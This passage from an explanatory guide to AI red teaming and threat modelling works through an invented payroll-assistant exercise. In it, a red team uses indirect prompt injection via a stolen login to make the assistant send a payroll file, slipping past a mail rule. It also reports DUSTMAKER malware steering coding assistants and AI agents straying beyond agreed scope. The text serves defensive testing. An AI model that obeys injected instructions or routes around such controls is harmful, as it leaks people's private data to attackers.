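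A stricter developer could say that an agent with a command line always has access to a sensitive system. Rizwan comes close to this view when he writes that letting such an agent read strangers' text effectively gives every GitHub user a command line. Under that interpretation, applying the Rule of Two would have revealed the problem. But the result depends on how strictly the developer interprets "sensitive", so applying the rule still requires much judgement.

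Human approval, the exception in Meta's rule, can also fail. If the clerk has to approve dozens of routine actions a day, she may stop reading them. Approval works better when she is asked rarely and shown exactly what will leave the company and who will receive it. Even then, she has to judge whether the request is genuine, and an attacker may have written the email that makes it look genuine.

Applied strictly, the rules also exclude much of an assistant's useful work, because ordinary office tasks involve reading outside email, finding a file and replying. The company could split the work between sessions, with one agent reading outside email and another handling payroll, but it would then have to control what passes between them. If the first agent writes a summary and the second treats it as trusted, the outsider's instructions could reach the payroll agent through the summary.

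## Building a realistic threat model for a deployed AI product

The payroll company now has a long list of possible attacks and can't test them all. A threat model, which describes the likely attackers, helps it choose which to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting the model from potential harms rather than a catalogue of techniques, because the findings are then more likely to concern real-world risks.

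### From the harm back to the paths

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest finding the harms by asking what the product can do and where people use it. For the payroll assistant, possible harms include a stranger getting the payroll file, a worker's wages going to the wrong account, and the whole staff receiving a convincing but false message.

The company then takes one harm and asks what has to happen just before it. The payroll file could reach a stranger through the assistant's send function, an image address, the clerk's own email or a download from the shared drive. The company works backward from each route in the same way. For example, the assistant can send only a file it has opened, and it can open the payroll file only in the session of someone with permission. It will act for the outsider only if the outsider's text reaches the model. The company stops when it reaches something the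 attacker already has, such as the clerk's email address.

The result is an attack tree with few dead ends. A team that starts from a technique, such as a jailbreak, may work hard to make it succeed and then find that it leads to nothing an attacker wants.

The model's limitations can also rule out some attacks. Larger models can often read instructions written in base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small model may not understand the code, so testing it with encoded instructions would probably waste time. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed users' instructions better, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. If the payroll company switches to a more capable model, it should reconsider the attacks it had ruled out.

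### Goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy

Research papers on attacks against machine learning usually describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy in relation to the model alone. Apruzzese and colleagues extend all four to the whole system.

A real attacker usually wants more than to make a model err. They may want to harm everyone who shares a service, or to fool both a person and a classifier with the same web page. The payroll thief wants to get the file and sell the bank details before anyone notices. With a goal stated this precisely, the red team also knows when to stop.

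A threat model has to cover what the attacker knows about the software around the model and what they can do to it. Many papers let the attacker feed the model any input, which is realistic only if the surrounding software would let that input through. Apruzzese and colleagues also want the threat model to state whether the attacker can read or change each component, and exactly what output they see. For example, a label with a confidence score helps an attacker more than a label alone.

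The strategy is the plan that connects these, and it may bypass the model's inputs and outputs. Apruzzese and colleagues cite published attacks, including one that tampers with the hardware and another that uses a device's electromagnetic signals to gain information about the model.

For the outsider, the company might write down the following.

| Component | What the outsider knows | What the outsider can do |
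|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | Limited: the supplier's advertising | Send it messages, but not see its decisions |
| Model | Perfect if anyone can download it | Reach it only through emails the assistant retrieves |
| System prompt | Zero, apart from guesses | Neither read nor change it |
| Assistant's permissions | Limited: the supplier's public instructions | Use them by hijacking a session |
| Shared drive | Zero | Nothing directly |
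| Payroll clerk | Limited: her name and job title | Write to her |

The company can check most of these entries. If the payroll clerk's name isn't on its website, for instance, the outsider has to find her some other way, and several paths take more effort.

Apruzzese and colleagues then add costs. The company can use the expected-value formula to estimate how likely an attack is, then combine that with the damage to judge the risk. Deleting the payroll records would do a lot of damage, but it would earn this outsider nothing unless they could demand a ransom for a copy. The company might rate the attack as unlikely from the payroll thief and likely from an extortion group.

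### Open, closed and invisible systems

How much an attacker can learn by trial and error depends partly on the type of system. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public, as with the early language model GPT-2. A closed system is proprietary, so users can send it inputs and see its outputs but can't inspect its code or components. Some closed systems are free and unlimited, while others charge users or restrict the number of queries.

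People affect an invisible system by what they do, but they don't operate it and may not know whether, when, or why it has reacted. For example, the administrators of a network intrusion detector see its alarms, but an intruder may notice only that a connection later stopped working.

The type depends on the attacker as well as the product, since every system is open to its own developers. The payroll assistant is closed to the clerk, who can ask it questions and read the answers, but invisible to an outsider who can only send email. If the outsider steals a junior engineer's password, the assistant changes from invisible to closed for them, and they can start experimenting with it. A product can also mix types. Gmail's malware detection was invisible to people sending attachments, but it contained an open model that Google had published.

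If the company gives a chat window to a red team that is imitating the outsider, the team can see every answer and adjust its wording within seconds. That puts it in a much better position than a stranger with an email account, so its success rate would be a poor estimate of the stranger's.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

Microsoft's AI red team describes each attack under five headings: system, actor, TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures), weakness and impact. In the payroll case, the system is the assistant plus the mailbox and drive it can reach, and the actor is the outsider. The tactic is getting in, the technique is indirect prompt injection, and the procedure is the exact email and the steps needed to repeat the attack. The weaknesses are that the model can't reliably distinguish the clerk's instructions from a stranger's and that the assistant can send attachments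 without approval. The impact is the loss of the file.

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one attack may use several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts, so the scheme suits chains like the Cline release.

Microsoft's five headings don't separately cover what the attacker knows or how much the attack costs them, so they aren't enough to decide whether an attack is realistic. The four headings from Apruzzese and colleagues cover the attacker's knowledge but not the weakness being exploited, which a company often can't identify until someone has found it. The payroll company could use the four headings to choose its attacks and Microsoft's five to record what happened.

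### Who is likely to attack

The company also needs evidence about which attackers to include. One source is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports on what Google sees attackers doing with AI. Much of it covers attackers using AI against ordinary targets, for instance to write phishing emails, so the company has to pick out the parts about attacks on AI products.

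Fraudsters want a system to approve something false, as in the Chinese tax case. They have a reason to attack a model if it decides whether they get the money.

Resellers want access to a model that somebody else is paying for, and Storm-2139 used stolen keys to get it. @IT's *「攻撃者もAIリソースが欲しい」 Googleが暴く9つの最新AI悪用事例* (2026), a Japanese summary of Google's February report, describes a busy black market in such keys, some of them stolen through flaws in open-source AI tools. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group added that attackers were registering accounts automatically and moving from one free trial to the next. Attackers who do this don't break in, so a threat model that begins with an intrusion would miss them.

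Data thieves increasingly treat AI software as a way into a company. The May report says criminals such as the group TeamPCP had begun targeting AI systems and their software dependencies. Some attackers then tried to move into the wider network to deploy ransomware or extort the owner. In other cases, the thieves wanted the AI assets themselves. According to @IT's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, which covers Google's September report, intruders stole drug research and an in-house AI model from a healthcare organisation, threatened to publish the data and demanded a ransom. Thieves also took source code, prompts and secret keys from a company that generates media with AI.

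Attackers who try to copy a model, which is called model extraction, often have ordinary customer accounts. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed the attempts against Google's models to private companies and researchers around the world. In one campaign, attackers sent more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises. They probably wanted to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says it detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. By September, according to @IT, one campaign had used more than 100 million prompts, and attackers were spreading their queries across thousands of stolen logins and fraudulent accounts. Google considers model extraction mainly a risk to companies that develop or provide models. The payroll company rents its model, so it can leave extraction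 out of its threat model.

Insiders start with access that outsiders have to gain. A dishonest payroll clerk, for example, could open the payroll file without using the AI assistant. An assistant is more useful to insiders if it can reach things they can't, such as when a junior engineer uses one that handles everyone's requests through a single account with broad access. Reports on outside groups contain little about a company's own staff, so the company has to rely on its records of who has access to what.

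Some states may want the weights of a leading model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, ranks possible weight thieves in five levels of capability. The first is amateurs, the second is professionals who look for easy opportunities, and the third is criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth is the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services, and the fifth is the top-priority operations of the most capable ones. A developer of leading models might plan for the top two levels. The payroll company has no weights to protect, though a foreign service could still want its payroll data.

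There is less public evidence about states than about the other groups. In 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on leading models by the state-backed groups it tracks, but a successful theft by such a group might be the hardest to detect. @IT's account of the September report includes spies among those seeking companies' AI-related intellectual property.

### The access attackers would have in practice

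A threat model can identify the right attacker but overestimate their access. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI models or data what outsiders could see and change in their systems. They then compared the answers with the access that research papers assume for six kinds of attack. Each kind was possible against some of the systems, but the papers often assumed access that few companies allow.

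About a third of respondents (32.8%) let outsiders send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but not access the training data or the model itself. A quarter gave outsiders no access to any of these. Another 7.4% accepted inputs but hid the outputs, which is roughly the access the payroll thief had. White-box evasion would have been possible against only 4.1% of the systems, and black-box evasion against 34.6%.

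The difference was also large for poisoning. Grosse and colleagues cite a review of 16 poisoning papers, 13 of which assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. The other three assumed more. In practice, 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. However, some of those companies collected part of the data from public sources, where an attacker could tamper with it before it was collected. Almost half of all respondents also adapted models made by somebody else, which an attacker could tamper with before the company received them.

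Eight of the 11 papers on black-box evasion used attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a query limit in that range, while 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100 and about 16% set no limit. The 4.8% figure understates the research's relevance, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on systems with higher limits or no limit. Including those systems raises the share to about 29%, as Grosse and colleagues point out in their discussion of model stealing. An attack that needed only a few queries could reach at most about 44%.

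The survey shows only the access that companies knowingly allow, and attackers may be able to get more. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps, which found that 41% of the apps using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Anybody with such an app could try to extract the model from their own phone. In the survey, only 7.7% of respondents said their model was publicly available. The samples differ, but some developers may also not realise how much access they have given.

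Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and the access they gave outsiders. That access may depend more on what the company sells. The sample leans towards Europe and dates from mid-2023, when few companies had assistants that read email and opened files, so its figures are a better guide to classifiers than to the payroll assistant.

### Three products compared

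The same method gives different results for different products. The table compares a bot that uses a company's help pages to answer the public's questions, an agent that writes code and can run commands, and a classifier that scores card payments on a bank's own servers. The bot and the agent use rented models. The entries are judgements based on the cases so far, not measurements.

| | Public question-answering bot | Coding agent | Fraud classifier |
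|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Reseller of access, or data thief | Criminals who attack software suppliers | Card fraudsters |
| Goal | Free use of the model, or stored chats | Secret keys and publishing tokens | Approval of payments with stolen cards |
| Starting access | Can type to the bot and read its replies | Can post a bug report or publish a code package | Can attempt payments and see whether they go through |
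| Cheapest path | A key left in public code, or a database with no login | Instructions in something the agent reads | Payments that resemble the real cardholder's |
| Attack not worth testing | Copying the rented model through the bot | A jailbreak that produces offensive text | A gradient-based attack that assumes a copy of the model |

The coding agent is the only one of the three whose easiest attack path clearly runs through a language model, and criminals have already tried something similar. @IT reports that TeamPCP's DUSTMAKER malware can hide a settings file in a programmer's project so that an AI coding assistant runs the attackers' commands. The malware also puts extreme requests in its own code comments, apparently so that an AI security scanner will refuse to analyse it. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultants, warns that a single tampered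 data source or extension can let attackers use a trusted agent to explore and move through a company's network.

The bottom row is valid only while the facts behind it remain true. If the bank moved its classifier into a phone app, fraudsters could extract a copy and compute gradients on it. If the bot's owner trained a model on data that competitors lack, a competitor might find the model worth copying. The company should record why it left out each attack, so that somebody notices when the reason no longer applies.

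### Worst case or likely case

Many researchers would object to leaving out attacks because they look unlikely. They prefer to assume that the attacker knows everything about the system, on the old principle that security should not depend on keeping a design secret. The Gmail study supports them, since hiding which parts of a file the model read did not stop attackers who could train enough substitute models. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that criminals and state-backed groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers who deploy autonomous groups of agents. Because attackers are improving, a threat model based on what criminals could do last year may soon underestimate them.

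But a team that works on improbable attacks has less time for likely ones. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that research should examine attackers with perfect knowledge, but they think companies can reasonably put common threats first because testing is expensive. They also mention a 2020 forecast by the market research company Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. The handful of such cases in the AI Incident Database that year doesn't suggest a share anywhere near that high. A company that had divided its security budget according to the forecast would probably have spent too little on protecting its logins.

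Considering only the worst case also reveals little about a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. An unlimited attacker could therefore jailbreak the payroll assistant's model, so a team would learn more by measuring how much work the jailbreak takes.

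Separating design from testing resolves much of the dispute. At a design meeting, assuming that the outsider can make the model output anything takes almost no effort and leads to useful limits on what the assistant may open and send. Testing every way of producing that output would take a lot of work and might not change those limits. The payroll company can therefore assume the worst about the model when it sets permissions, and use likely attackers to decide how its red team spends its time. A developer whose weights interest a foreign state has less freedom to do this, because it can't undo a theft and the thief may be very capable.

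A related criticism is that some jailbreak studies ignore easier sources of the same content. A study may count a chatbot's explanation of how to pick a lock as a success, although anyone can find the same explanation with a web search. The jailbreak helps an attacker only to the extent that it improves on their next-best source, and in this case it may not improve on it at all. The developer may still want to prevent the answer, for example to protect its reputation, but that is a different harm and belongs in the threat model as a separate entry.

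The criticism is weaker when the model does work for the attacker instead of repeating information. In one Microsoft test, Bullwinkel and colleagues jailbroke a language model so that it would try to scam people, then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The combined system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim, which a web page can't do. Criminals seem to see some value in jailbroken models too. Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent AI model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. A realistic jailbreak test would compare what the same person can do with and without the model.

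### Harm without an attacker

An attacker-based threat model leaves out failures nobody intends. Bullwinkel and colleagues include these by allowing the actor in their scheme to be an ordinary user. They think harmful content is probably worse when someone receives it by accident than when an attacker works to get it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

Microsoft's team has tested for failures that can occur even when the user doesn't want anything to go wrong. In one test, the team played chatbot users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm, to see how the model responded. In another, it looked for gender bias in an image generator by writing prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender, generating 50 images from each prompt, and labelling the results by hand.

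We can't predict such failures by looking for the path of least resistance, because these users aren't choosing a method of attack. The number of failures depends on how often people use the product and how often it fails. Suppose the payroll clerk asks the assistant to send a file to Sam in accounts, and it chooses a Sam who works for a supplier. If this happened once in 10,000 messages and the company's assistants sent 5,000 a month, a file would go to the wrong person about every two months, although an attacker who succeeded that rarely would probably give up.

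Some precautions help with both kinds of harm. If the assistant shows the clerk the full address before it sends anything, she may notice that it belongs to the wrong Sam or to an outsider. A filter for injected instructions would not help with the wrong Sam, because in that case the only instructions came from the clerk.

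## Planning and running an emulation exercise across the whole system

The payroll company knows from its threat model which attacker to imitate, but not whether that attacker would get the file. It brings in a three-person red team for two weeks to find out. The exercise, like the outsider's costs, is invented, but its stages follow published practice. Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, divide an engagement into defining the attacker's objective, analysing the target, gaining access to it or building a copy, developing the attack, launching it and analysing the impact.

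### From intelligence to a list of steps

According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, Google's AI red team first decides who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then works out how that person would proceed. The payroll company's attacker is a thief who sells personal data. Some evidence supports this choice, since Google's threat reports describe criminals who break into companies through the companies' AI software. The thief has a few hundred dollars, no account at the company and no training in machine learning.

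The objective is to copy the payroll file to a place where the thief can read it. Making the assistant write something offensive would not count, and neither would breaking into a server that provides no route to the file.

The team lists the steps the thief might take and looks for each one in ATT&CK or ATLAS. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also use entries from these frameworks whenever a suitable one exists.

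| Possible step | Catalogue | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Search the internet for exposed storage | ATT&CK | Active Scanning |
| Log in with a stolen password | ATT&CK | Valid Accounts |
| Email hidden instructions to the payroll clerk | ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection |
| Get the file out of the company | Both | Exfiltration (a tactic, so the team must add the exact method) |

Defenders can use these labels to look up which steps their monitoring should catch, but the labels don't give enough detail to repeat an attack. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same prompt injection entry for a test in which they wrote malicious instructions across an image, which has little in common with an email to a payroll clerk. The team therefore writes out each procedure in full. It also notes the version of each catalogue, because MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026 and some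 steps may now fit an entry in either catalogue.

### Rules of engagement

The payroll company and the team agree on the limits in writing before anyone sends an email. Fabian and Rosenblatt describe Google's rules, which place few restrictions on what its team may target but strictly limit how it behaves. The payroll company adapts these rules, and each restriction leaves something untested.

| Google's rule | The payroll company's version | What the team can't test |
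|---|---|---|
| Attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet fully owns and manages | Attack the company's accounts, shared drive and assistant, but not its suppliers' servers | A break-in at a supplier |
| Do not coerce, bribe or threaten anyone | The same | A clerk who sells the file |
| Never have access to real customer data | Use a fake clerk and a fake payroll file | Mistakes that exist only in real accounts, such as a permission nobody remembered to remove |
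| Keep a detailed log of everything | The same, including every answer the assistant gives | Nothing, though the team works more slowly |

The ownership rule restricts the payroll company more than it restricts Google, because Google develops its own models and the payroll company rents one. The Drift thefts showed how much an attacker can reach through a supplier. The team can't attack the supplier, but the company can give the team a token like those the supplier holds, limited to fake mailboxes, and let the team test what the token can access.

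The company should also get the supplier's written permission to test the rented model. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading model providers often don't protect good-faith security research. Without permission, the supplier might mistake the team for criminals and close the company's account halfway through the exercise.

Google creates synthetic accounts that its team may attack, which keeps an exercise realistic without putting customers at risk. The fake clerk needs the same permissions as a real clerk and a mailbox full of plausible messages about pay. If the mailbox were almost empty, the assistant would find the team's email whatever the clerk asked, and the attack would look easier than it is. If the team finds a flaw that would expose real data, it records the flaw and goes no further, as Google's team does.

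An assistant that can send messages could also leak information by accident during the test, so the team uses only outside addresses that it owns, and one manager has the authority to switch the assistant off. A team that uses its own AI agents needs technical limits on what they can reach, because agents have gone outside the agreed scope in some exercises.

Sinha and colleagues assign duties to both the host and the team. The host says what it wants to learn, protects the team legally and lets it publish after a grace period. The team puts the host's goals first, stays within the limits and discloses what it finds responsibly. The two sides should also agree in advance who will tell other affected companies, because wording that hijacks the host's assistant may also work against every other customer of the same product.

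### Choosing a starting position

The team could start where the thief would, with only the clerk's email address, or the company could assume a breach has already happened and give the team an ordinary employee's account. Starting outside shows how hard it is to get in, but the team might spend both weeks on the mail filter and learn nothing about the systems behind it.

Starting from an assumed breach lets the team test the later steps sooner, but a real thief would first need to get into the account. If a thief can get a working password 30% of the time, and the team finds that the remaining steps work half the time, the whole path works only 15% of the time. At Google, the traditional red team sometimes breaks into an internal system to get the AI red team into position, so the first step is carried out rather than assumed.

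The payroll company combines the two. The team starts outside, and if it has made no progress by the fourth day, it receives the password of a fake junior engineer. This replaces buying a stolen password, which would mean paying criminals.

The team also has to decide whether to attack the live system or a copy. According to Harguess and Ward, penetration testers usually work on a replica or in a staging environment (a separate copy that developers use for testing), while a red team may attack the live system. A copy is safer, but it may lack the real mail filter, the real permissions and anyone watching the alarms. The team buys its own subscription to the assistant for practice and makes its real attempts on the company's live system, against the fake accounts.

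### The attack

Sinha and colleagues write that conventional red teams look for easy weaknesses before complicated ones because attackers do the same. By the earlier cost estimates, the best first move is the $40 check on whether the assistant acts on outside email at all.

The team's first email asks the assistant to reply to the sender with one agreed word. The reply would be harmless, but it would show an outsider that the instructions had worked. The mail filter blocks the email, so the team rewrites it as a dull note about a salary survey, which the filter lets through. A staff member who has not seen the email then plays the clerk and asks the assistant ordinary questions about pay in 50 separate sessions, but the assistant never sends the word.

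The team searches for exposed storage and finds none. On the fourth day it receives the engineer's password and logs in, because the company doesn't yet require a physical security key. The engineer can't open the payroll file but has the same assistant as everyone else, so the team can now ask it questions and read the answers. In an afternoon of trial and error, the team finds wording that the assistant follows much more often.

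The team emails the clerk from the engineer's address, with new instructions to send the payroll file to an outside address. The assistant opens the file and tries to send it, but an ordinary mail rule blocks outgoing attachments that contain bank details. The team changes the destination to the engineer's own address, which the rule does not cover. The assistant sends the file 12 times in another 50 sessions. The team opens the engineer's mailbox in a browser and reads the salaries.

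The successful attack used a password, then the model, and then a gap in a mail rule. A team that tested only the assistant from outside would have reported no successful attacks, and a team that tested only the engineer's account would have reported that it couldn't open the payroll file.

### Testing something that answers differently each time

An assistant may follow the instructions in an email in one session and ignore them in the next, so a single attempt can't show that an attack is reliable or that the product is safe. Van Tuyl therefore advises testers to retry each attack several times, log every input and output, and record the conditions under which it worked.

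If each try succeeds with chance *p*, it fails with chance 1 − *p*. When the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with chance (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>. So the chance of at least one success is:

**1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>**

The email from the engineer worked in 12 of 50 sessions, or 24%. At that rate, if the clerk asks about pay once a week and the email stays in her mailbox, the thief has a 56% chance of getting the file within three weeks and a 94% chance within ten. With only 50 sessions, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 14% to 37%, so the three-week chance could be anywhere from roughly 36% to 75%.

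The 50 failures of the first email are easier to misread, because the attack could still have a small chance of working. To find the upper limit on *p*, the chance of success per try, the team calculates the value that would make 50 failures in a row only 5% likely. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup> = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 5.8% at 95% confidence. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.) At that rate, an attacker who made 100 tries would have only a 0.25% chance (0.05 × 0.05) of failing every time.

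The true chance may be far lower, or zero, but 50 trials can't show that. The team would need 299 failures in a row to bring the limit below 1%, and even at 1%, a thief with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company therefore has to estimate how many tries the thief would get. Each try requires the clerk to ask a question, and a hundred strange emails to one mailbox would attract attention. A thief who emails a hundred companies that use the same assistant gets many more tries without sending many emails to any one of them.

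The team also has to check how many of its sessions tested the model. Suppose the log shows that in the first 50 sessions the assistant's software retrieved the team's email only eight times, because other messages matched the clerk's questions better. The model then had only eight chances to follow the email's instructions. Eight failed attempts are consistent with a success rate as high as about 31% per retrieval, so they are very weak evidence that the model resists injection. The team therefore records separately whether the email got past the filter, whether the software retrieved it, whether the assistant opened the file and whether the file left the clerk's account.

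### When tries are not independent

The formula is wrong if one try affects another or if the tries share a hidden cause. A mail filter with fixed rules will treat identical emails the same way, so after the first failure the team learns nothing new from the other 49. A model with its randomness turned off can behave similarly.

An attack can look more dangerous than it is when one unknown factor affects every try. Suppose there is an even chance that the supplier has added a classifier that always catches the thief's wording. If it hasn't, the wording works 10% of the time. The average chance per try is 5%, and treating the tries as independent gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 50. The real figure is about 50%, because every try fails if the classifier is there. A thief who sends the same wording to a hundred companies may have this problem too, since one update from the supplier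 could stop all the attempts.

People also learn during an attack. Later tries become more likely to work as the thief improves the wording after each visible failure, but less likely if defenders notice the early tries and block the sender. The payroll team's second email succeeded because the team had learned from the engineer's assistant. The 6% limit from the first email didn't apply to it, because that limit covers only one wording, sent from outside, to the version of the model running that week.

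A team can reduce these problems by varying the wording, the fake clerk and the day, then reporting the results for each group separately. It should start a new session for each try so that text from earlier tries doesn't remain in the prompt. If the supplier updates the model during the exercise, the team has to count the tries before and after the update separately.

### Comparing the log with what defenders saw

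Fabian and Rosenblatt give three purposes for an exercise log. It provides an audit trail that protects live systems and the red team. Defenders can use it to tell the exercise from a real attack. After the exercise, both sides use it to compare notes on what the defenders detected and missed.

The second purpose can interfere with the third. If the payroll company's security staff can look at the log whenever an alarm sounds, they may dismiss the alarm as a test, and the company won't learn how they would have responded. A manager who takes no part in the defence could instead hold the log. The security staff would then record their first decision about an alarm before asking the manager whether the red team caused it.

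The payroll company's comparison might look like this.

| Red team's step | What the defenders recorded | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the first email from outside | The mail filter blocked it | Nothing, because the filter blocks hundreds a day |
| Logged in as the engineer | A login from a new device | Nothing |
| Sent the clerk instructions from inside | An ordinary internal email | Nothing |
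| Got the assistant to send the file outside | A blocked attachment, with an alarm | Asked the clerk's manager whether she had made a mistake |
| Got the assistant to send the file to the engineer | An internal email from the clerk | Nothing |

The defenders noticed the blocked attachment but blamed the clerk, because the mail log showed only that her account had sent it. To find the real cause, they would have needed a record of what the assistant had read just before it acted.

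Fabian and Rosenblatt warn that attackers who use AI move so quickly that sensitive data may be gone before an alarm reaches the security staff. The payroll team's log should therefore record the time of each step, so that the company can see how long its staff took to respond and whether the file had left by then.

The team then writes what Google calls an attack narrative, an account of the attack for the people who run and defend the product. Harguess and Ward want the report to cover the full chain of events, including the points where defenders could have noticed something, the risks, and the recommended repairs. The payroll narrative would explain how the thief got from a junior engineer's password to the salaries, and include the outside email and the storage search that failed. A reader who saw only "24% injection success" might try to fix the model and miss that anybody with the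 engineer's password could send instructions to the clerk's assistant.

Teams differ on who proposes the repairs. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks and leaves the mitigations to the product's developers. Sinha and colleagues see reporting as joint work, in which the red team demonstrates the flaw, argues fairly for its importance, and works with the host on a repair.

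### What the tools cover

A red team's tools affect what it finds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a team testing a bank. Lockpicks help the team test the doors, but they would look suspicious if it tried to talk its way past an employee. The payroll team might use three free tools, each of which covers a different part of its exercise.

PyRIT, a toolkit from Microsoft's AI red team, automates attacks on AI systems. Its project page for version 1.2.1 lists a scanner for repeatable tests, a graphical interface for manual testing and a framework for building new attacks. PyRIT can carry on a conversation over several turns and adapt to the replies. It can also test a complete application through a web browser, so the payroll team could use it to ask the clerk's questions in 50 separate sessions.

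PyRIT would not tell the team whether the file had really left. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026), an industry evaluation by the Cloud Security Alliance, points out that PyRIT does not itself model an agent's state, permissions or use of tools. If a tester uses it to tell a model that it is now an administrator, the answer shows whether the model goes along with the claim, but not whether the server would accept the model's commands. *PyRIT Assess*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates version 1.0.0 to 24 July, so releases since the evaluation may have closed some of the gaps.

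Garak, from Nvidia, runs ready-made probes that test language models and dialogue systems for problems such as jailbreaks, data leaks and prompt injection. Its project page, *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, compares it to nmap and Metasploit, which conventional testers use to map networks and exploit known flaws. AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, lists version 0.14.0, from February 2026, as the latest release. The payroll company could use garak to compare models before renting one, but garak wouldn't test the company's mail rules or the engineer's password. According to Rubinlake, PyRIT 1.0.0 adopted some of garak's techniques, so the two AI tools overlap.

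MITRE's Caldera covers the conventional side. MITRE's *A Scalable, Automated Adversary Emulation Platform* explains that a user builds a profile of an attacker and launches it in a network to see which steps work and which the defenders detect. The core program is a server for directing the attack, built around ATT&CK, and plug-ins extend it. Gitpedia's *Caldera* lists version 5.3.0, from April 2025, as the latest release at the end of May 2026. Caldera could help the payroll team find what a thief could reach from the engineer's computer. The core program has no obvious way to persuade an assistant to open a file, although MITRE (2024) mentioned plug-ins for AI.

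None of the three would have suggested moving from the failed outside email to the engineer's account, or from the blocked address to an internal one; people made those decisions. When Microsoft introduced PyRIT in 2024, it wrote that automation does not replace manual probing, and that its own team automates routine tasks and uses the results to find areas that need a closer look.

Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI red-teaming tools were research code, often not regularly maintained, and ignored the software around the model. They want AI tools that work with conventional ones. Until such tools exist, the team itself has to combine the records from each tool, which is much easier if all the tools use the same clock.

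### One discipline or two

The payroll exercise needed people who could write an injection and people who knew how to use a stolen login. Published research rarely covers both kinds of attack, according to the counts that Sinha and colleagues use. The AI papers also left out the pre-engagement stage, in which the team and the owner agree on goals and rules.

The counts come from a review by several of the same researchers. They are weaker evidence than they look, because a search for papers on AI red teams will mostly find papers about attacking AI. They do show that someone who learned the work from either set of papers would be unprepared for half of the payroll exercise.

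Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a specialised branch of conventional red teaming, but others think the two are too different to merge. Gavin Klondike, a panellist quoted in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security*, calls AI red teaming more holistic because it also covers safety, ethics and how the system behaves. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts consider attacking a model with prompts closer to stress-testing software than to conventional red teaming.

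Some people on this side also want separate bodies to handle reports of AI flaws. In conventional security, a person who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes after an agreed time. A coordination centre often passes messages between the companies affected. An AI flaw may affect many models from different developers, so the finder may not know whom to tell. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a proposal by Longpre and colleagues for centres that label each report and send it to whoever has subscribed to that label. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports on one of its Llama models, and a government agency might subscribe to reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity.

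Sinha and colleagues reply that conventional security has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices, which all once seemed new, so extending its rules, tools and disclosure centres to AI should be faster and cheaper than building replacements. They accept that AI requires new skills. A merged team might need a psychologist to judge a chatbot's effect on distressed users, randomised tests for unpredictable behaviour, and support for testers who have to read disturbing output.

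Sinha and colleagues also mention a flaw that let people extract training data from language models. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. They may be right, but a dedicated AI disclosure centre could also have provided that coordination, so the case doesn't settle who should coordinate disclosure.

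The dispute combines two decisions that a company or government could make separately, which are who tests the product and where the findings go. One team can test the whole product even if its findings about the model go to an AI disclosure centre and its findings about the mail server go to a conventional one. The teams also don't have to merge completely. Google's AI red team is separate from its traditional one but regularly works with it. The payroll company mainly needs somebody who can follow the attack from the engineer's account into the assistant and out again. Neither side reports a trial in which a merged team and separate teams attacked the same product with the same time and budget, which would be the most direct way to compare them.

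### Failures that neither kind of team looks for

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began in the military as a way of questioning plans and assumptions, but that conventional and AI red teams have both narrowed it to attacking things that already exist. This leaves out social and organisational failures, such as a bad decision about what to build or a monitoring process that nobody follows. Their paper, which came out before the one by Sinha and colleagues, also calls for AI red teams to learn from conventional security.

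One proposal is for red teams to question a system at seven stages: first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, they would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. Lawyers, managers and people who know the field would take part, because technical testers may not recognise every kind of harm.

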